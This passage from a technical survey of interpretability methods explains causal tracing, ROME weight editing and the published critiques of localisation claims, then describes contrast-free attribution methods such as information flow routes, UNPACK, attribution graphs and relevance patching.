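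Each of these states is the whole residual stream at one position, so it includes everything earlier layers added. To find out which components mattered, Meng and colleagues also restored only MLP outputs or only attention outputs, in windows of several neighbouring layers. At the subject's last token, restoring MLP outputs had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

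A further test restored a clean state at the subject's last token but froze the MLP outputs there at their corrupted values. Clean states in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those in higher layers kept most of it. Freezing attention outputs did not produce this pattern. This suggests that an early clean state helps by giving the middle MLP blocks input from which the subject can be identified, and that these blocks have finished processing it by the higher layers.

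Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle MLP blocks recall stored facts about a subject at the subject's last token, and that attention in later layers copies this information to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any one of the middle blocks could store a given fact equally well.

They tested this by editing the model's weights, using a method they called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). Inside an MLP block, a matrix W turns a vector of hidden activations into the block's output. ROME treats W as a memory that returns a stored value for each key. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, it takes the average hidden activations for "Space Needle" as the key k, searches for an output v that makes the model answer "Paris", and changes the matrix:

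W′ = W + abᵀ, chosen so that W′k = v

The edit adds the vector a to the block's output in proportion to how strongly the hidden activations point along b. ROME computes a and b so that the edit disturbs other keys as little as possible. On 10,000 question-and-answer records, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. Meng and colleagues took this success as confirmation that middle MLP blocks store facts.

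### Noise against a different subject

Zhang and Nanda repeated the tracing experiment on GPT-2 XL, but replaced the subject with another one instead of adding noise. They collected 145 pairs of prompts for this, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". They restored windows of five MLP blocks at the subject's last token. The effect had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak hardly stood out with a replaced subject, whether they measured probability or logit difference. Across several window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with a replaced subject.

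This could mean that noise exaggerates the role of the middle MLP blocks, or that replacement hides part of it. For example, the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum are both famous monuments in European capitals. Patching between them misses a middle block that adds only this shared information, but noise removes that information too. Zhang and Nanda do not claim that the results with noise are illusory, and on some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, replacement gave the sharper peak.

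However, if the model stores the city in the middle blocks, shared information can't fully explain the weak peak. The two prompts have different answers, so a block that supplies "Paris" for one should supply "Rome" for the other, and patching should detect the difference. The weak peak is therefore evidence against the idea that a few middle blocks hold most of the information that distinguishes one landmark's city from another's.

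The measured effect also depends on how many layers are restored at once. When Zhang and Nanda restored MLP blocks one at a time, using noise and measuring probability as in the original study, the peak at layer 15 was fairly weak. They then compared the effect of restoring a whole window at once with the sum of the single-block effects within it. Restoring the blocks together gave a peak 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high for windows of three, five and ten layers respectively. The blocks may do something together that none of them does alone, or a wide window may prevent corrupted information from entering between restored layers. Either way, a peak centred on layer 16 is little evidence about layer 16 itself, because it comes from restoring a group of layers.

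The apparent importance of the subject's last token depends partly on the measure. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the subject with noise, the effects at that token totaled 1.74 times those at the subject's middle tokens using probability, but only 0.77 times using logit difference.

### What noise does inside the model

During training, a model receives only the embeddings of real tokens. An embedding with a lot of noise added may not resemble any of them, so the first layers may pass unusual values to the layers above. A component may then behave very differently from how it behaves on real text. If restoring a clean state improves the answer, part of the improvement could come from repairing damage that never occurs in normal use.

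Zhang and Nanda looked for signs of this in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They corrupted the second "John", either with noise or by replacing it with "Mary", and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. All the heads they detected belong to Wang and colleagues' circuit, but the two corruptions detected different sets of heads. When they measured effects by probability, replacement detected one name mover head and three S-inhibition heads. Noise detected no name movers, two S-inhibition heads and a duplicate token head that replacement missed. Both methods missed most of the name movers.

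Noise also reversed the measured effect of head 0.10, a duplicate token head, which normally helps but appeared to make the answer worse. This head is in the first layer, so it reads the noisy embedding directly, and its usual attention pattern largely disappeared.

On clean prompts, the name movers put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the right name. Replacing tokens produced the same pattern with the two names swapped. With noise, the heads split their attention, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. This split alone doesn't show that the model is in an unnatural state, because a real sentence in which a third person gives the drink might also split their attention. Restoring the S-inhibition heads, which direct the name movers' attention, gives better evidence. It brought back the whole logit difference after replacement (a recovery of 1.04) but only 0.49 of it after noise,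 which suggests that the noise had disrupted the name movers in some other way as well. Zhang and Nanda call their evidence tentative, but it is one reason they prefer replacing tokens and would use noise only when no suitable replacement exists.

### Localisation and editing

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether causal tracing identifies the best layer to edit. They used GPT-J, which has six billion parameters, and 652 facts that it completed correctly. For each fact, they traced the effect of restoring MLP outputs in windows of five layers. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers in turn, and measured success with a rewrite score:

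rewrite score = (P after − P before) / (1 − P before)

Here P is the probability of the false answer, so a score of 1 means the edit raised this probability to 1. If tracing shows where to edit, a fact should be easier to change at layers where its tracing effect is large.

Hase and colleagues found that edits to GPT-J were not more successful where the tracing effect was larger. At layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. In a regression, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite score, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and both together explained 94.8%. For many facts, the tracing effect was largest well outside the layers that researchers usually edit, for example at layers 1–3 or 16–20, yet the edits still worked.

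These figures partly reflect a ceiling effect. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation to predict, and most of what the choice of layer explains must come from the failures at the last layer. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and tasks, where the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average. This left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. That largest gain came from a task designed to resemble causal tracing, in which the edit had to make the model answer correctly despite noise on the subject. The main result also held for a second dataset, for GPT-2 XL, and for other measures of success, including how well an edit carried over to paraphrases.

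Three claims about a layer had become mixed up in this debate:

- Restoring the layer's clean output brings back the answer.
- The layer's weights store the fact.
- Editing the layer is the best way to change the fact.

Causal tracing tests whether restoring a state brings back the answer, which doesn't establish that the fact is stored there. For example, restoring the clean embeddings of the whole subject would undo the noise completely and bring back the answer every time, but the embeddings only need to identify the landmark so that later layers can look up its city. Any other restored state may likewise contain the answer, or only what later layers need to find it. The test with frozen MLP outputs is better evidence because it shows that recall depends on what the MLP blocks compute, but it still doesn't identify the weights that hold a particular fact.

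Hase and colleagues showed that the first claim doesn't support the third. A successful edit doesn't support the second claim either, because ROME worked at almost every layer they tried, and an edit can override what other layers contribute. The middle MLP blocks may store facts despite these results. Hase and colleagues still consider causal tracing informative about where a model carries factual information during a run. They also credit it with drawing attention to the subject's last token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens.

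### Patching a dormant direction

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how an edit could succeed in a layer that doesn't store the fact. They studied a finer kind of patching, which changes a component's activations along only one direction. If v is a vector of length 1, and p is how far the activations extend along v, the patch replaces p with its value p′ from another run:

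patched activations = original activations + (p′ − p)v

Researchers often find v with distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to look for a direction that changes the model's answer in the intended way when patched.

Makelov and colleagues illustrate the danger with a tiny network that copies its input x. It has three hidden values, h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. The first value is disconnected because the output doesn't depend on it. The second is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but is always 0. Only the third carries x to the output. The table shows what happens when x is 1 and the patch comes from a run where x is 5.

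| Direction patched | Hidden values afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h₁ | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h₂ | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h₃ | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| h₁ and h₂ in equal parts | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

The last patch works as well as patching h₃, although patching h₁ or h₂ alone has no effect. The activation along the combined direction differs between the two runs because of h₁, and can change the output because of h₂. Patching it uses the difference in h₁ to switch on h₂, which is never active in a normal run. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, because someone who saw only the output would conclude that the network reads x from this direction.

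Real MLP blocks have plenty of room for this. In GPT-2 small, each block has 3,072 hidden activations but only 768 output values, so its output matrix has a nullspace of at least 2,304 dimensions, where changes to the activations don't affect the output. Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in MLP block 8 on the IOI task. This block lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, but Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes little. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction for whether the giver's name comes first or second, then patched along it between prompts that differ only in the order of the names. For comparison, they did the same in the residual stream after layer 8. In the table, a loss above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average after patching.

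| What they patched | Loss of logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in MLP block 8 | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its nullspace part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All of MLP block 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that name movers can't read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP direction loses most of its effect without the part that can't reach the output, and patching the entire block slightly helps the right answer. The residual stream direction passes both checks. Makelov and colleagues considered another explanation, that two directions in the block both carry the order of the names and normally cancel each other out. They think this is unlikely, partly because they found a direction with an even stronger effect after giving the MLP block random weights.

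"Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?" tested factual recall in GPT-2 XL. Patching a learned direction in an MLP layer could change the model's answer about where the Eiffel Tower is from "Paris" to "Rome". The effect disappeared without the direction's nullspace component, which the layer's output weights map to zero, and patching the whole MLP block did almost nothing.

This also helps explain ROME's success. For a block with hidden activations x and output weights W, a ROME edit adds (b·x)a to the output. Makelov and colleagues compared this with a variant of direction patching that replaces x with x − (v·x)v and so adds −(v·x)Wv. Both add a fixed vector, scaled by how far x extends along some direction. They searched for the v that came closest to reproducing each edit, and in layers 20 to 35 the two interventions were very similar on all their measures. When they removed the nullspace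 part of v, the rewrite score fell below 0.001. An edit can therefore work by activating a dormant pathway, whether or not the block stores the fact, which would account for Hase and colleagues' results. Makelov and colleagues point out that this isn't a fault in an editing method, because an edit is supposed to change the model. But the edit's success isn't evidence of where the fact was stored.

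### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that patterns spread over many activations naturally extend into the nullspace, and that finding them reveals something real about the network. In their view, researchers who check whether a patch still works without its nullspace part can end up dismissing correct explanations too.

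Their example is h₃ in the tiny network, which everyone agrees carries the input. The direction (0, 0, 1) splits into a nullspace part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Using only the remainder, without rescaling it, they get an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the correct direction fails the test. They say rescaling the remainder to length 1 would make the failure worse, but it removes the failure, because the patched hidden values become 1, 1.6 and 1.8, and the output is 5. However, the supposedly illusory direction also gives 5 after rescaling, because the network has only one output and so every remainder points the same way. The test therefore can't separate the two directions in this network, which supports part of the objection. A real MLP block has hundreds of output dimensions and doesn't have this problem.

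Makelov and colleagues had already acknowledged that the distinction in the tiny network is artificial, because rotating its hidden values can make the illusory direction the natural one. Their argument about real models relies on treating attention heads and MLP blocks as separate units with different functions.

Wu and colleagues also dispute the evidence from real models. The MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. They often see about 85% in their own work with DAS. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a 46.7% loss of logit difference is large for a single component, because three such components together would change the answer. Both the 4.2% and the 46.7% are informative, but the low flip rate makes it hard to say that a researcher using DAS in the normal way would have been fooled.

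The criticism of the experiment on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so it only had to produce one particular answer. Many directions could do that without representing anything general. The conference version of the paper, by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), reports that the effect is strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset. Atticus Geiger, one of the developers of DAS, co-wrote both that version and the reply.

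The two groups largely agree about the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI experiment, patching in the residual stream flipped 70% of answers, while patching in the MLP block flipped 4%. They concluded that the block carries hardly any information about the order of the names. A successful patch is enough to show that a direction can control the answer, but showing that the model uses that direction on ordinary prompts takes more evidence, such as which components write to it and which read it. Makelov and colleagues recommend checks of this kind, and prefer to search in the residual stream, where no information at that position can bypass the patch.

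### Unnatural states without noise

Replacing tokens avoids noisy inputs, but the patched run can still contain combinations of values that no real prompt would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025, for ICLR 2026) gives a geometric example. Suppose a component has two activations, which on real inputs always fall within a circle of radius r around zero. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) are both natural. A patch that takes the first value from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the circle. Enough patches of this kind will produce an unnatural state unless the natural region is a rectangular box aligned with the activation axes.

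Grant and colleagues then tested three existing methods: DAS, adding the average difference between two classes, and replacing activations with a reconstruction from learned features. All three produced states further from the natural ones than ordinary variation would explain. They stress that this doesn't make the methods invalid, because whether an unnatural state does harm depends on the claim. If the change lies entirely in the nullspace of the next matrix, it can't affect that matrix's output, so it is harmless to a claim about that output.

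The harm comes when the patch activates a hidden pathway. Grant and colleagues built a small network that labels an input A if at least one of three hidden units is active, and B otherwise. One of these units is inactive on every natural input. They took the average difference between A and B inputs and added it to two B inputs. The network then labelled both A, but it did so for one of them only because the patch activated the normally inactive unit, so that result shows nothing about how the network recognises A.

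A patch can also have side effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the network, the same patch produces A in some contexts but a third answer, C, in others where C would not normally appear. A researcher who tested only the first contexts would think the patch had no side effects. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far patched states are from natural ones and testing patches in varied contexts.

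Grant and colleagues also tried to reduce the problem by penalizing DAS for producing patched states far from natural states with the same properties. In a seven-billion-parameter model, a small penalty brought patched states closer to natural ones without reducing accuracy. In an artificial task, it also helped the learned directions work on new classes. The penalty doesn't guarantee that hidden pathways stay inactive, and they have no general method for telling harmful cases from harmless ones.

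### The storage claim on newer models

Work from 2026 supports a more limited version of the original claim, that MLP blocks in early to middle layers do important processing at the subject's last token when a model recalls a fact. The evidence that a particular layer stores a particular fact is much weaker.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) provides the best support for the weaker claim. It traced facts in four models, including diffusion models, which fill in hidden tokens instead of writing strictly from left to right. In all four, it found an early site at the subject's last token, where MLP blocks dominate, and a late site at the answer position, where attention dominates. The tracing followed Meng and colleagues' procedure, so it couldn't by itself rule out an effect of the noise. But a gradient-based method pointed to the same early site, and removing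 MLP blocks confirmed the range of layers. Recall was more spread out in the diffusion models.

The layers that causal tracing identifies vary from model to model. *Moir* (2026), which proposes an editing method, reports a peak at layer 4 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, much earlier than the middle-layer peak in GPT-2 XL. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) repeated Meng and colleagues' experiments on Gemma-2-2B and chose layers 3 to 10 for editing. Both papers still use causal tracing to help choose where to edit, although *Moir* states that the MLP weights it identifies don't store facts in isolation.

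The traced layer can also change with the wording of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's link with Paris to layer 16 using "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", to layer 12 using "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and to layer 20 using a third sentence. For the Space Needle, two wordings gave layers 18 and 14. These are only a few examples, but rephrasing a prompt should not change the layer if the fact is stored in a fixed place. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) found a more systematic difference in three models with seven or eight billion parameters. Formulas and verbal descriptions of a rule had their largest effects in earlier layers, while specific instances of the rule had theirs in middle layers.

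*Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites follow-up work on more models that supports Hase and colleagues' conclusion, and uses gradients instead of tracing to choose which layers to edit. Tracing can still be a reasonable starting point. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared ways of choosing layers in Gemma 3. Edits succeeded 95.22% of the time with layers chosen by tracing and 94.77% with the last three layers. Tracing had a larger advantage on a stricter test of whether edits generalise, at 75.01% against 70.90%. Choosing layers separately for each input did slightly better, at 76.25%.

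These studies cannot check their answers against the true location of a fact, because nobody knows where an ordinary model stores it. *LACUNA* (2026), a testbed for methods that make models forget information, points out that using one localisation method to judge another is circular, since it shows only whether the two agree. It therefore chooses which parameters will hold a piece of information before training the model on it. Researchers can then compare a method's answer with a known location, although a model trained this way may not store information as an ordinary model does.

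## Tracing information flow without a contrast prompt

To avoid choosing a contrast prompt, some researchers run the model once on an ordinary prompt, store every vector that its components add to the residual stream, and work backwards from the prediction to find which vectors made up most of each sum. This measures a component's contribution, which is how much of a sum came from it in an unaltered run, whereas patching measures its causal effect, which is how much the output changes when someone alters the component. The two can differ, for example when a component adds a large vector in a direction that has no influence on anything later.

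### Information flow routes

Ferrando and Voita's alternative to patching is called information flow routes. The nodes in its graph are states of the residual stream rather than components. Each token position has two states per layer, one after attention and one after the MLP block. The edges are the vectors that add up to each state. The state after an MLP block is the sum of the previous state at that position and the block's output. The state after attention is the sum of the previous state at that position and the vectors the heads bring in from that position and earlier ones.

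To separate what the heads brought in, Ferrando and Voita write the output of a head at position p as

output at p = Σⱼ αₚⱼ f(xⱼ)

Here αₚⱼ is the attention weight from p to position j, and f(xⱼ) is the vector that the head's value and output matrices produce from the state at j. Before a head reads a state, the model normalises it, which includes dividing it by its standard deviation. If the attention weights and the standard deviation are treated as fixed, each head's output is a sum of one vector per source position. On a 15-token prompt, the 12 heads in a layer of GPT-2 small add 180 such vectors at the last position.

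Each vector z then gets a score for how close it is to the sum y:

proximity(z, y) = max(‖y‖ − ‖z − y‖, 0)

The bars stand for the L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. Dividing each proximity by the total for all the vectors in the sum gives shares that add up to 1. Suppose three vectors add up to y = (3, 2), so that ‖y‖ = 5:

| Vector | ‖z − y‖ | ‖y‖ − ‖z − y‖ | Proximity | Share |
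|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ = (3, 0) | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0.75 |
| z₂ = (0, 3) | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| z₃ = (0, −1) | 6 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The algorithm uses these shares to walk backwards through the model:

1. Start at the final state of the last position.
2. Calculate the share of every vector that goes into this state.
3. Keep the edges whose share is above a threshold, and add the states they come from to a list.
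4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each state on the list until the walk reaches the token embeddings.

Ferrando and Voita used thresholds of 0.03 and 0.04 for GPT-2 small, applied to each step separately rather than to the whole route. An edge with a share of 0.05 therefore stays in the graph even if the state it leads to supplies only 0.05 of the next state, and the product of the two shares is 0.0025. A threshold of 0.04 would also remove ten heads with a share of 0.03 each, although together they supply 0.3 of the state. The same threshold is stricter for a longer prompt, because the total is divided among more vectors. MLP blocks tend to score higher than heads, partly because the method divides attention into many vectors but leaves each MLP block's output whole.

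### Cancellation and the choice of answer

In the example, z₃ reduces the sum from (3, 3) to (3, 2) but gets no score. The formula also penalises a vector for overshooting the sum. If z₂ were (0, 4) and z₃ were (0, −2), the sum would still be (3, 2), but the proximity of z₂ would fall to 0 and z₁ would get the whole score, even though z₂ would be the only vector increasing the second entry. Two components that largely cancel can therefore both drop out of the graph.

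The score also doesn't depend on which answer a researcher wants to explain. It compares each vector with the whole state, which is the same whether the question is why the model preferred "Mary" to "John" or to "the". A negative name mover head, which lowers the logit of "Mary", can still get a positive score if the rest of its output points the same way as the state. In the graph, it then looks the same as a head that raises the logit.

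### What the routes contain

On GPT-2 small, the routes for greater-than, like those for IOI, included most of the heads that researchers had found by patching. The routes were similar in OPT-125m, which has the same number of layers and heads. The overlap with patching results supports the method, but using it as support conflicts with Ferrando and Voita's argument against patching. If patching results were mostly a product of the chosen template, matching them would be poor evidence that the routes are right.

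Ferrando and Voita's method took 5 seconds for a batch of 50 IOI prompts. ACDC, an automated method that uses patching to decide which edges to keep, reportedly took 8 minutes on a single GPU. Their claim that their method is about 100 times faster than patching is based on this comparison. The advantage over attribution patching must be much smaller, since attribution patching doesn't need a separate run for each component either.

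A bigger advantage is that the method works on any text, even when nobody has a task or contrast in mind. Ferrando and Voita scored the components of Llama 2-7B on 1,000 sentences of web text. They counted a head as a previous token head if it drew more than half of its influence from the preceding token at least 70% of the time. Almost all of these heads were by far the most important in their layers. Other heads in the lower layers carried information between the pieces of a word that the tokeniser had split, and were important only for the later pieces.

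Ferrando and Voita then compared web text with code, arithmetic and other languages. The most important heads for addition were among the lowest-scoring on web text, and different heads stood out for code and for non-English text. Addition and subtraction mostly shared their heads, but a few were active for only one of the two. The weights of some heads also suggested specialisation, such as a code head that tended to promote tokens like "iOS" and "Xcode". These heads contribute more to some kinds of text than to others, but Ferrando and Voita did not test whether the model needs them for those kinds of text.

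They also found that the heads and MLP blocks added almost nothing at the first full stop in a text, except in the first and last few layers. That full stop played the same role for later tokens as the marker that opens the text. This was true even when it was part of an abbreviation, as in "St. Thomas". A researcher patching between two prompts chosen for a task would have had little reason to examine the first full stop.

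### Signed credit and three branches

*Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) addresses two weaknesses of information flow routes. The scores have no sign, and the method follows only what a head copies through its values, not the queries and keys that determine where it attends. The paper's method, UNPACK, also needs only one ordinary run, with no gradients or extra training.

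UNPACK starts by giving each component credit equal to the amount its output at the last position adds to the logit difference between the possible answers, say "Mary" and "John". A head that favours "John" therefore starts with negative credit. The algorithm then passes credit back in two stages.

The first stage divides a head's credit among the source positions it read from, in proportion to how far each position's vector points in the relevant direction. At the start, this direction is the one that favours "Mary" over "John". Further back, it is the direction of the output that the attention layer or MLP block wrote. If the three vectors in the earlier example were the parts of such an output, their projections onto it would be 9, 6 and −2, and their shares would be 0.69, 0.46 and −0.15. The vector that points against the sum gets negative credit instead of none. An MLP block's credit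 is divided among its neurons in the same way.

In the second stage, each source position's credit splits into three equal parts:

- The key part goes to components that wrote at the source position, according to how much each contributed to the attention score with the query held fixed.
- The query part goes to components that wrote at the position where the head is, according to how much each contributed to the same score with the key held fixed.
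- The value part goes to components that wrote at the source position, according to their share of the value the head copied.

A neuron has only one branch, and credit goes to the components that contributed to its input. The process repeats until all remaining credit reaches the token embeddings. A researcher can then list whole paths, each labelled with the branches it took, or add up the credit for each token.

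Signed shares can become unstable. If two contributions are 10 and −9, they add up to 1, so their shares are 10 and −9, and a few such steps would produce enormous scores. UNPACK therefore sets a minimum for the denominator:

denominator = ± max(|Σr|, 0.8 Σ|r|), with the sign of Σr

Here r stands for the individual contributions. For contributions of 10 and −9, the denominator becomes 15.2 and the shares become 0.66 and −0.59. This keeps the scores within bounds, but the shares now add up to only 0.07, so most of the credit passing through that step disappears.

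Chen and colleagues tested the branches on IOI by starting the walk from a chosen group of heads instead of from the answer. They ranked the attention heads that fed into that group and compared the rankings with four connections in Wang and colleagues' account. The table gives the median rank of the highest-ranked head in each feeding group, where 1 is the strongest.

| Connection | Branch in the original account | Rank on that branch | Rank on other branches | Rank on that branch with layer 0 included |
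|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-inhibition to name movers | Query | 1 | Key 10 | 3 |
| Duplicate token to S-inhibition | Value | 1 | Key 4, query 13 | 1 |
| Induction to S-inhibition | Value | 2 | Query 3, key 5 | 5 |
| Previous token to induction | Key | 3 | Value 9, query 10 | 7 |

In every row the branch in the original account ranks best, although only narrowly for the induction heads. The main rankings leave out the heads in layer 0, which receive a lot of credit on any prompt. Chen and colleagues suggest that these heads act like a constant bias. To check, they ran the method on prompts with three different names, none repeated. Among the heads feeding the S-inhibition heads, duplicate token head 3.0 fell from 4.39% of the credit to 0.21%. Head 0.1, which Wang and colleagues also list as a duplicate token head, rose from 10.82% to 14.65%. UNPACK traces a prediction without a contrast prompt,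 but Chen and colleagues needed one to separate the heads that respond to the repeated name from those that are always active.

The signs make it possible to see suppression. In the Mary and John sentence, the second "John" should make the model less likely to answer "John", but it also supplies a copy of the name. Chen and colleagues compared its credit for the answer "John" with three other figures, each as a percentage of the prompt's total positive credit:

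| Token and answer | UNPACK | Information flow routes |
|---|---|---|
| Second "John", for "John" | 7.3 | 4.8 |
| First "John", for "John" | 22.2 | 11.2 |
| In a three-name prompt, the giver's name, for that name | 23.9 | 7.2 |
| In a three-name prompt, the giver's name, for another name | 8.7 | 7.2 |

UNPACK gives the second "John" slightly less credit for its own name than it gives a token in that position for an unrelated name, which suggests that suppression cancels the copying. Information flow routes give the same 7.2 in the last two rows because they don't depend on the answer. In five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the second mention always got less credit than the first, and in three its credit was negative. Chen and colleagues don't take the stronger pattern as evidence that UNPACK is more accurate, because nobody knows what the correct credit would be.

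The equal split between branches is also a convention. A head that always attended to the previous token, regardless of the text, would still pass two thirds of its credit through its queries and keys. UNPACK can therefore rank the inputs within a branch, but it doesn't measure how much each branch matters relative to the others.

### Attribution graphs

Heads and MLP blocks are large, and each does many unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) instead trace learned features, which researchers can often describe in a few words, such as "say a word starting with D". The team applied the method to an 18-layer test model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. Their graphs of these features take several steps to build.

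First, they train a network called a cross-layer transcoder to imitate the model's MLP blocks. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the imitated MLP output at that layer and every later one. Training rewards the network for matching the real outputs and penalises it for having many features active at once. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token.

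Replacing the MLP blocks with the transcoder gives a replacement model. The best one for the 18-layer model had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Explaining particular answers requires a closer match, so researchers build a local replacement model for each prompt. They add an error term at each layer, equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's output, and freeze the attention patterns and normalisation denominators at their values in the original run. The output then matches the original model exactly, but the error terms guarantee this, so the match isn't evidence that the features work the way the model does. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the match also holds only for the given input, because the error terms are specific to that input.

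With everything else frozen, one feature's effect on another is linear:

edge from s to t = activation of s × weight from s to t

The weight is the sum over every route from s to t that runs through the residual stream and the frozen heads without passing through another feature. For instance, a feature with activation 4 and weight 0.5 adds 2 to the target, and one with activation 3 and weight −0.2 subtracts 0.6. If these are the only edges, the target's input is 1.4. Nodes can be features, token embeddings, error terms or output logits. The edges into a feature always add up to its input before the activation threshold is applied.

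Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune them, Ameisen and colleagues drop the signs and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If A is the matrix of these values, then the influence of one node on another over paths of every length is

A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Pruning removes the nodes and edges with the least influence on the output. With the usual settings, about a tenth of the nodes remain and the graph explains about 20% less of the behaviour. Pruning ignores whether an edge is positive or negative, but the remaining edges keep their signs.

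For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", the graph has three main paths, one each from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for each word activate features for saying its first letter, and these promote "DAG". This description is much more specific than a list of heads and MLP blocks. "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect it mostly affects where the heads attend, which the graph doesn't explain.

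The error terms can hide the explanation as well. They feed into other nodes but have no inputs, so a path traced back to one stops there. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a malware request with scrambled spelling, it refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace what had activated the refusal features.

### Explaining where heads attend

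Freezing attention patterns can remove the most interesting part of an explanation. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph has an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, which shows that the model copied the name but not why the heads attended to that token. When the model answers "B" to a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph connects "B" to the letter in the list of options but does not explain how the model identified this option as correct. Ameisen and colleagues describe their graphs as essentially useless in many cases like these.

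A few months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added a way to explain attention scores. A head's score for a pair of positions is a product of the query at one position and the key at the other. If each of these is a sum of features, the score can be multiplied out:

(q₁ + q₂) · (k₁ + k₂) = q₁·k₁ + q₁·k₂ + q₂·k₁ + q₂·k₂

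Each term shows how much one pair of features raises or lowers the score. Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to an edge, to identify which heads' scores to examine. This calculation was impractical with the original graphs, because the number of routes through successive heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. They therefore switched to features learned from the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge covers a single layer. The drawback is that effects through the MLP blocks are no longer linear.

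For "Aunt Sally", the scores came partly from features that detect any name and partly from features for the names of aunts and uncles. Earlier heads had moved the information that "Aunt" came before "Sally" to the "Sally" token. In the multiple-choice question, heads attended to the option where "correct answer" features were active. The original graphs left out these steps.

Kamath and colleagues' method explains a head's score for one position but not the whole attention pattern, because the attention a position gets also depends on the scores of the other positions. Suppose a head gives "Sally" a score of 4 and ten other positions a score of 1 each. "Sally" then gets about 67% of the attention. If the other positions also scored 4, it would get 9%, though the explanation of its own score would be the same. The researchers can decompose the other positions' scores too, but they have to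 search by hand for the ones that matter.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, 2026) addresses the same problem using one ordinary run and no replacement model. Its method, ACC++, identifies the small part of the residual stream that causes a head to attend from one position to another. Franco calls this part a signal, and ACC++ also identifies the components that sent it. When Franco compared IOI prompts in several languages, the model often reused the same components but sent different signals between them. A graph showing only which components are connected would miss this difference.

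### Relevance patching

The same idea of freezing parts of the model can also improve patching estimates. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, combine attribution patching with layer-wise relevance propagation, an older family of methods that start from a network's output and pass credit back one layer at a time. Their score for a component is

score = (contrast output − clean output) · ρ

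RelP replaces the gradient in attribution patching with a coefficient ρ, which it computes in a backward pass with different rules. These rules treat attention weights, normalisation denominators and part of each activation function as constants. Where the model multiplies two signals, the rules give half the credit to each. RelP still needs only two forward passes and one backward pass.

The rule for activation functions shows why this can help. Many models use a function called SiLU, which multiplies its input x by a gate σ(x) between 0 and 1. Near x = −1.28, its slope is almost exactly zero. If the contrast prompt changes x to 1.28, the output rises by 1.28, but the gradient predicts almost no change. With the gate frozen at its clean value of 0.22, the predicted rise is 0.56, which is still too low, but the component isn't missed. On one set of GPT-2 Large scores, RelP had a correlation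 of 0.956 with true patching, while attribution patching had almost none.

RelP is faster than patching and often more accurate than attribution patching, but the objection about contrast prompts still applies. A component with the same output on both prompts gets a score of 0, however good ρ is.

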